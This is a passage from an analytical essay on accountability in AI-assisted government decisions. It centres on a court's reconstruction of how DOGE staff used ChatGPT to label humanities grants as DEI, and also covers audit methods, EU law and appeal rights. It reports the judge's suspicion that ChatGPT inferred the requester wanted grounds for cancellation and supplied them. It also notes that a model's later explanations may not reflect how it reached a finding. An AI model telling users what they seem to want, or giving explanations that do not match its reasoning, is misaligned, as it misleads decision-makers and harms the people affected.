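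SNAP agencies face the same limit. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes reviews in which an experienced worker checks a case, often only selected parts such as income, before the benefit goes out. States generally lack the staff to do this for every case, so the study simulates choosing cases by their estimated risk of error, by specific errors that an AI tool has flagged, or by both. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but the selected cases will contain more errors than usual. To estimate the overall error rate, an agency also needs a random sample or a method that corrects for how it chose the cases.

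The clinical-notes audit described above used a method that learned where the model was weak and concentrated its checks there. It showed that the model fell short of a set standard with fewer checks than any alternative except one that was given the weak categories in advance.

Storage is a minor burden by comparison. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes, so 1,000 of them would take up at most 20 megabytes, not counting the documents. Size matters more for systems that make thousands of decisions a second.

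Privacy is harder to reconcile with re-reading. Solozobov recommends storing personal information as hashes, and Ojewale and colleagues advise preferring descriptive data to raw text. A hash of the doctor's letter can prove that a copy is unaltered, but nobody can read the letter from it. The council therefore has to keep the letter in a separate store with restricted access, log who opens it, and decide how long to keep it. The EU's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an applicant can appeal later.

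Even readers with the full file can judge only what is in it. If the doctor never mentioned that the applicant also needs help at night, a second reader will probably make the same mistake as the first, and their agreement will look reassuring. The sample also leaves out people who were put off by the form and never applied. An audit can measure how many readers count two bad days a week as "substantial", but it cannot settle where the threshold should be.

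## Whether a traceable decision is an accountable one

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. For many of the grants, a spreadsheet recorded a one-sentence reason written by ChatGPT. Anyone with the spreadsheet could trace a cancellation to its recorded reason, but the recipients got to see it only through a lawsuit.

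### How ChatGPT classified the grants

In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) were reviewed. In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before.

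For each grant the staff had not flagged, Fox gave ChatGPT a short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered "yes" for all of these:

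| Grant | Reason in the spreadsheet, shortened |
|---|---|
| Digitising tapes of Boston Pops concerts | shares cultural heritage |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| An edition of laws inscribed in classical Rome | contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city codes | the industry influenced officials to favour plastics |
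| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | recognises those veterans' contributions |

It answered "no" for a West Texas programme in which veterans would discuss war literature, because the programme focused on veterans.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied them. This is a guess, and the wording of the question could by itself explain many of the answers. Almost any history project relates in some way to somebody's culture, so "at all" set almost the lowest possible threshold.

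The numbers in the case count different things. Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT, according to a list of court exhibits published by one of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026). DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon found that the government had ended 1,057 grants because of the DEI label. ChatGPT probably answered "yes" a different number of times, because Fox also gave the label to every grant that NEH staff had flagged, as ACLS notes.

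These figures imply that the government cancelled around 400 grants without a DEI label. McMahon concluded that it had chosen them because the Biden administration had awarded them. The rule that anyone would infer from the spreadsheet, "cancel if DEI", does not explain these cancellations. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, wrote to Fox that cancelling a project was unjustified if the recorded reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

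### Whose classifications they were

In court, the government suggested that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out context and inform the stated reasons. The government also defended the cancellations as a legitimate way to follow an elected administration's priorities and reduce waste.

McMahon rejected these arguments on 7 May 2026. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and then adopted the answers. Fox called those answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for calling it DEI. When the government adopts such output in its official actions, McMahon wrote, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

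She held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices, but not to pay out the money immediately. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, is now considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

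If other courts follow this reasoning, a public body will struggle to blame a model for a finding such as "B: false". But the ruling gives the home-care applicant no way to show that the finding was wrong. The government had argued that a court would need to check whether each grant involved DEI. McMahon replied that the label's accuracy did not matter, because the government could not lawfully cancel a grant for involving DEI. The council, by contrast, may lawfully refuse people who do not need substantial help, so the applicant's case depends on whether the model's finding about her was correct.

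### What the court needed besides the spreadsheet

Fox's spreadsheet was a better record than the bare home-care log because it contained the description ChatGPT received, its answer and its reason. McMahon relied on the spreadsheet throughout the ruling. Without it, she could not have compared the description of a history of plastics with ChatGPT's explanation of why it was DEI.

The recipients had none of this when they lost their grants. A form letter told them that their project no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting money towards the President's agenda. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's name at the end of the letter. McDonald later testified that he had not known ChatGPT had been used.

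The court did not get the spreadsheet at first either. The government submitted 27 documents as its official record of the decision, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more.

The lawyers could also question the people involved under oath, which produced evidence that wasn't in the spreadsheet. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black people after the Civil War. The reason given in the spreadsheet was that the film explored an event that affected Black civil rights. When a lawyer asked Fox why that made it DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race." McMahon cited this answer in finding that the government had classified grants by race. When McDonald was shown several of ChatGPT's reasons, he conceded that they did not identify anything to do with DEI.

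Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a body that can demand answers and impose consequences, and here the court was that body. The spreadsheet made the court's work much easier, but it had existed for more than a year without anyone being held to account.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Some computer scientists would give more weight to proof that an agency follows its own rules. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A reader of the code can't tell whether the agency ran it, and some rules, such as those for choosing which tax returns to audit, have to stay secret. The paper proposes that agencies instead prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

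The proof uses cryptography and works roughly as follows:

1. Before deciding any cases, the agency publishes a commitment to its rule, $f$. This is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule, but the agency cannot change it without detection.
2. For each case, the agency makes a similar commitment to the inputs, $x$, and tells the person the outcome, $y$.
3. It supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that $y = f(x)$ for the sealed rule and inputs without revealing either of them.
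4. If a dispute arises, a court or oversight body can order the agency to open the envelope.

In a hybrid pipeline, the outcome comes from two steps:

$$y = R(M(x))$$

$M$ is the model and its prompt, which together turn documents into findings, and $R$ is the rule engine. A proof that covered only $R$ would take the finding "B: false" as given and add little to a replay. A proof that covered both would show the applicant that the same model and prompt had read everyone's documents, so no official could secretly have a friend's letter read more generously. A council that rents its model would need the supplier's help to produce such a proof.

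This would protect against favouritism. But if $M$ counts two bad days a week as less than substantial, the proof shows only that it does so for everyone. Kroll and colleagues recognise that a regular procedure can still apply a bad rule, and separately discuss methods for preventing discrimination.

In the grants case, Fox appears to have asked ChatGPT the same question about all 1,162 descriptions, so DOGE could probably have proved that this step was consistent. Consistency would not have made the criterion lawful, but committing to the whole procedure in advance could still have helped. If DOGE had committed to "cancel if DEI", it could not have produced valid proofs for cancelling the roughly 400 grants without that label.

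Handschuh and colleagues, like other builders of hybrid systems, instead let rules decide. For someone who wants to appeal, the main benefit is a narrower dispute. The home-care applicant learns that the council accepts her age and her lack of help at home, and that it refused her the allowance only because of condition B. A model that decided the whole case from a prompt might give her a paragraph that mixed all three conditions with remarks about her savings, and she would not know which point to answer.

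### What an applicant can contest

Even in a narrow dispute, the applicant needs reasons she can respond to. If the refusal letter states only that she does not need substantial help, she can't tell whether to challenge the facts or the standard. If it explained that her doctor reports two bad days a week, and that the council counts help as substantial only when it is needed on at least three, she could correct the number of days, argue that the regulations contain no such minimum, or decide that the council is right and not appeal.

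The legal scholar Danielle Citron made this kind of notice central to *Technological Due Process* (2008), which examined US agencies that had handed decisions to software. American law generally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the state takes away a benefit, and Citron argued that poorly designed systems undermined both. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied medical coverage to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in the law.

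A perfect log of those refusals would have shown the software correctly applying a rule that did not exist in law. Citron still wanted agencies to keep audit trails, because they cannot write a useful notice without a record of the facts and rules behind a decision. She also proposed that hearing officers explain in detail any reliance on a computer's decision, because people tend to trust computers too readily.

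Citron also argued that agencies should not automate decisions that call for a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule. "Substantial help" is such a standard. Language models have made it practical to automate decisions under it, but Citron's objection still stands. If a standard is left vague so that someone can weigh unforeseen circumstances, that person should be able to explain how they weighed them.

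Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh take a broader view of what a reviewer needs in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They draw on English administrative law, in which courts examine how a public body reached a decision as well as what it decided. They treat an automated decision as a process with four stages, which begins when an organisation chooses to use the technology. Applied to the two cases here, their stages look like this:

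| Stage | What the council should record | What happened with the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | why it uses a model for condition B, and who approved that | DOGE chose ChatGPT without telling the agency's head |
| Building the model | the prompt, any guidance on "substantial", test results | one question for every grant, with DEI undefined |
| Making the decision | the letter, the finding, the reason, any review by a caseworker | ChatGPT saw short descriptions, and Fox copied its reasons |
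| Investigation | appeals, audits and corrections | McDonald objected, and DOGE overruled him |

With these records, a tribunal could ask whether the council considered the applicant's bad days, whether it took anything irrelevant into account, and whether anyone authorised its reading of "substantial". A conventional log covers only part of the third stage.

Cobbe and colleagues want information that is relevant, proportionate and understandable to the person who needs it. More records do not automatically make a decision easier to review, and the applicant would probably learn more from one clear page than from thousands of log entries.

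### Whether people face a lower standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that officials do not always give good reasons either, and that critics of AI may be demanding more from software than from the people it replaces. Juries usually give no reasons. Judges do, but nobody can check whether those reasons led to the ruling, and psychologists have found that people often explain their choices with causes that played no part in them.

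When we ask a person to explain a decision, we expect an account of what they believed and what they were trying to achieve, not a description of their brain. Zerilli and colleagues think a comparable account should generally be enough for an automated system. Demanding more could deprive people of systems that decide better than officials do.

I think this argument is right about access to a model's inner workings. A tribunal doesn't need to trace a caseworker's neurons, so it shouldn't have to trace a network's numbers either. But the bare home-care log is still inadequate by the ordinary standard we apply to people. If a caseworker wrote only "B: not met", a tribunal would ask why, and few people would accept that as an explanation.

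A caseworker can also answer a lawyer who asks why two bad days were not enough, and her answer might reveal that she had misread the letter or that her manager had told her to refuse borderline cases. A model can generate an answer too, but this is new text that may have no connection with the original finding. A tribunal cannot discipline the model for a false answer, so it has to question whoever chose the model, wrote the prompt or approved the result.

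The grants case supports both sides of this exchange. Questioning Fox produced important evidence. But McDonald testified that he had been the final decision-maker, and McMahon disbelieved him because McDonald had written to Fox in April 2025 that the decision was Fox's. Zerilli and colleagues are right that people's accounts of their own decisions can be unreliable. The court could discover this because it had emails to compare with the testimony. That is a good reason to keep records of human decisions too.

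### One reading applied to everyone

Replacing many officials with one model also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 1,000 applicants each need help two days a week, and 20 caseworkers each handle 50 of them. If five of the caseworkers think two days are too few to qualify, they refuse 250 people. With one model, the council refuses all 1,000 if the model applies the rule strictly and none if it applies the rule generously.

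A refused applicant who reapplies and is randomly assigned one of the 20 caseworkers has a 75% chance of a more generous reading. With the model, she will probably get the same answer every time. But the caseworkers' 250 refusals are hard to defend, since those people lost the allowance only because of who opened their file. Treating everyone the same way is fairer if the reading is right, but does much more harm if it is wrong.

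A uniform mistake can be easier to correct. McMahon allowed the grant recipients to sue as a group because DOGE had put all the grants through one central process, so a single ruling could settle the question for everyone. She contrasted this with a Supreme Court case against Walmart, in which local supervisors had made employment decisions at their own discretion and the workers' claims had no common answer. In the home-care example, the 250 people refused by five caseworkers might have to appeal one by one. A successful challenge to the model's reading could help all 1,000 if someone noticed the pattern and the council reopened the other cases.

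A council can also test a model far more thoroughly than a caseworker. A caseworker given hundreds of edited versions of one letter would soon notice the repetition, and would probably take more care because someone was watching. A model could read them all quickly, without remembering the earlier ones. The council could then learn fairly precisely where the model's threshold lies and whether a doctor's writing style shifts it, and nobody has comparable information about most human officials.

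This is the best answer to the complaint that models are opaque, and it means a well-tested model could be easier to scrutinise than the people it replaced. But somebody has to run the tests, publish the results and act on them. Before anyone lost a grant, Fox could have written a definition of DEI, run the 1,162 descriptions through ChatGPT again and counted how many answers changed, but McMahon's account gives no sign that he did.

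Testing also describes how a model behaves in general, while an appeal concerns one person. If the model agrees with a panel of caseworkers 95% of the time, the applicant still does not know whether her case is among the other 5%. Besides the tests that justify using the model, the council needs a reason connected to her letter to justify refusing her.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law now deals with both records and explanations. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so the home-care pipeline would normally count as high-risk. The EU has postponed the main duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

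Article 12 will require automatic logs that help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. For most systems, it does not specify what each entry must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the log must include the input that produced a match and identify the people who verified it. A benefits log that recorded "B: false" with a time and a version number might therefore satisfy Article 12 without any record of how the model read the letter.

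Article 86 comes closer to covering the condition judgment. People can ask for an explanation when an authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system of this kind and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. In the home-care case, an honest account of the model's role would have to include that it decided condition B. The text does not settle whether the council would also have to explain why the model found B false, though one could argue that an explanation is not "meaningful" without this.

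A supplier might also try to avoid the high-risk category by arguing that a model that reads letters for a rule engine only does preparatory work. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. But it does not exempt systems that materially influence the outcome, and a model that decides a pivotal condition plainly does. It also does not exempt systems that profile people by using their personal data to evaluate things such as their health or behaviour.

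The Act would probably not have helped the humanities scholars if their case had arisen in Europe, because its list of high-risk uses includes essential public benefits but not research grants.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation, the law at issue in the SCHUFA case, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, resisted explaining its assessment, citing trade secrecy.

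The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's.

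This ruling probably covers a language model's judgment about whether a condition is met, although the case concerned a credit score. The home-care applicant's personal data include what her doctor wrote about her, and "B: false" comes from processing that data. A letter that reported only this finding wouldn't explain how the council had used the doctor's account. A complete log of the pipeline wouldn't be enough either if she couldn't understand it.

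The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a caseworker read the letter and made up her own mind, the applicant would have to use other rights to obtain reasons. The SCHUFA judgment suggests that the right might still apply if the caseworker always accepted the model's finding.

Where the right does apply, the Court's suggestion about different data could produce a useful explanation. The council could tell the applicant that the model would have found condition B met if her doctor had reported four bad days a week instead of two. To find that out, the council would have to run edited copies of the letter through the model. It could not just copy the model's written reason, because that reason may not describe the principles the model "actually applied".
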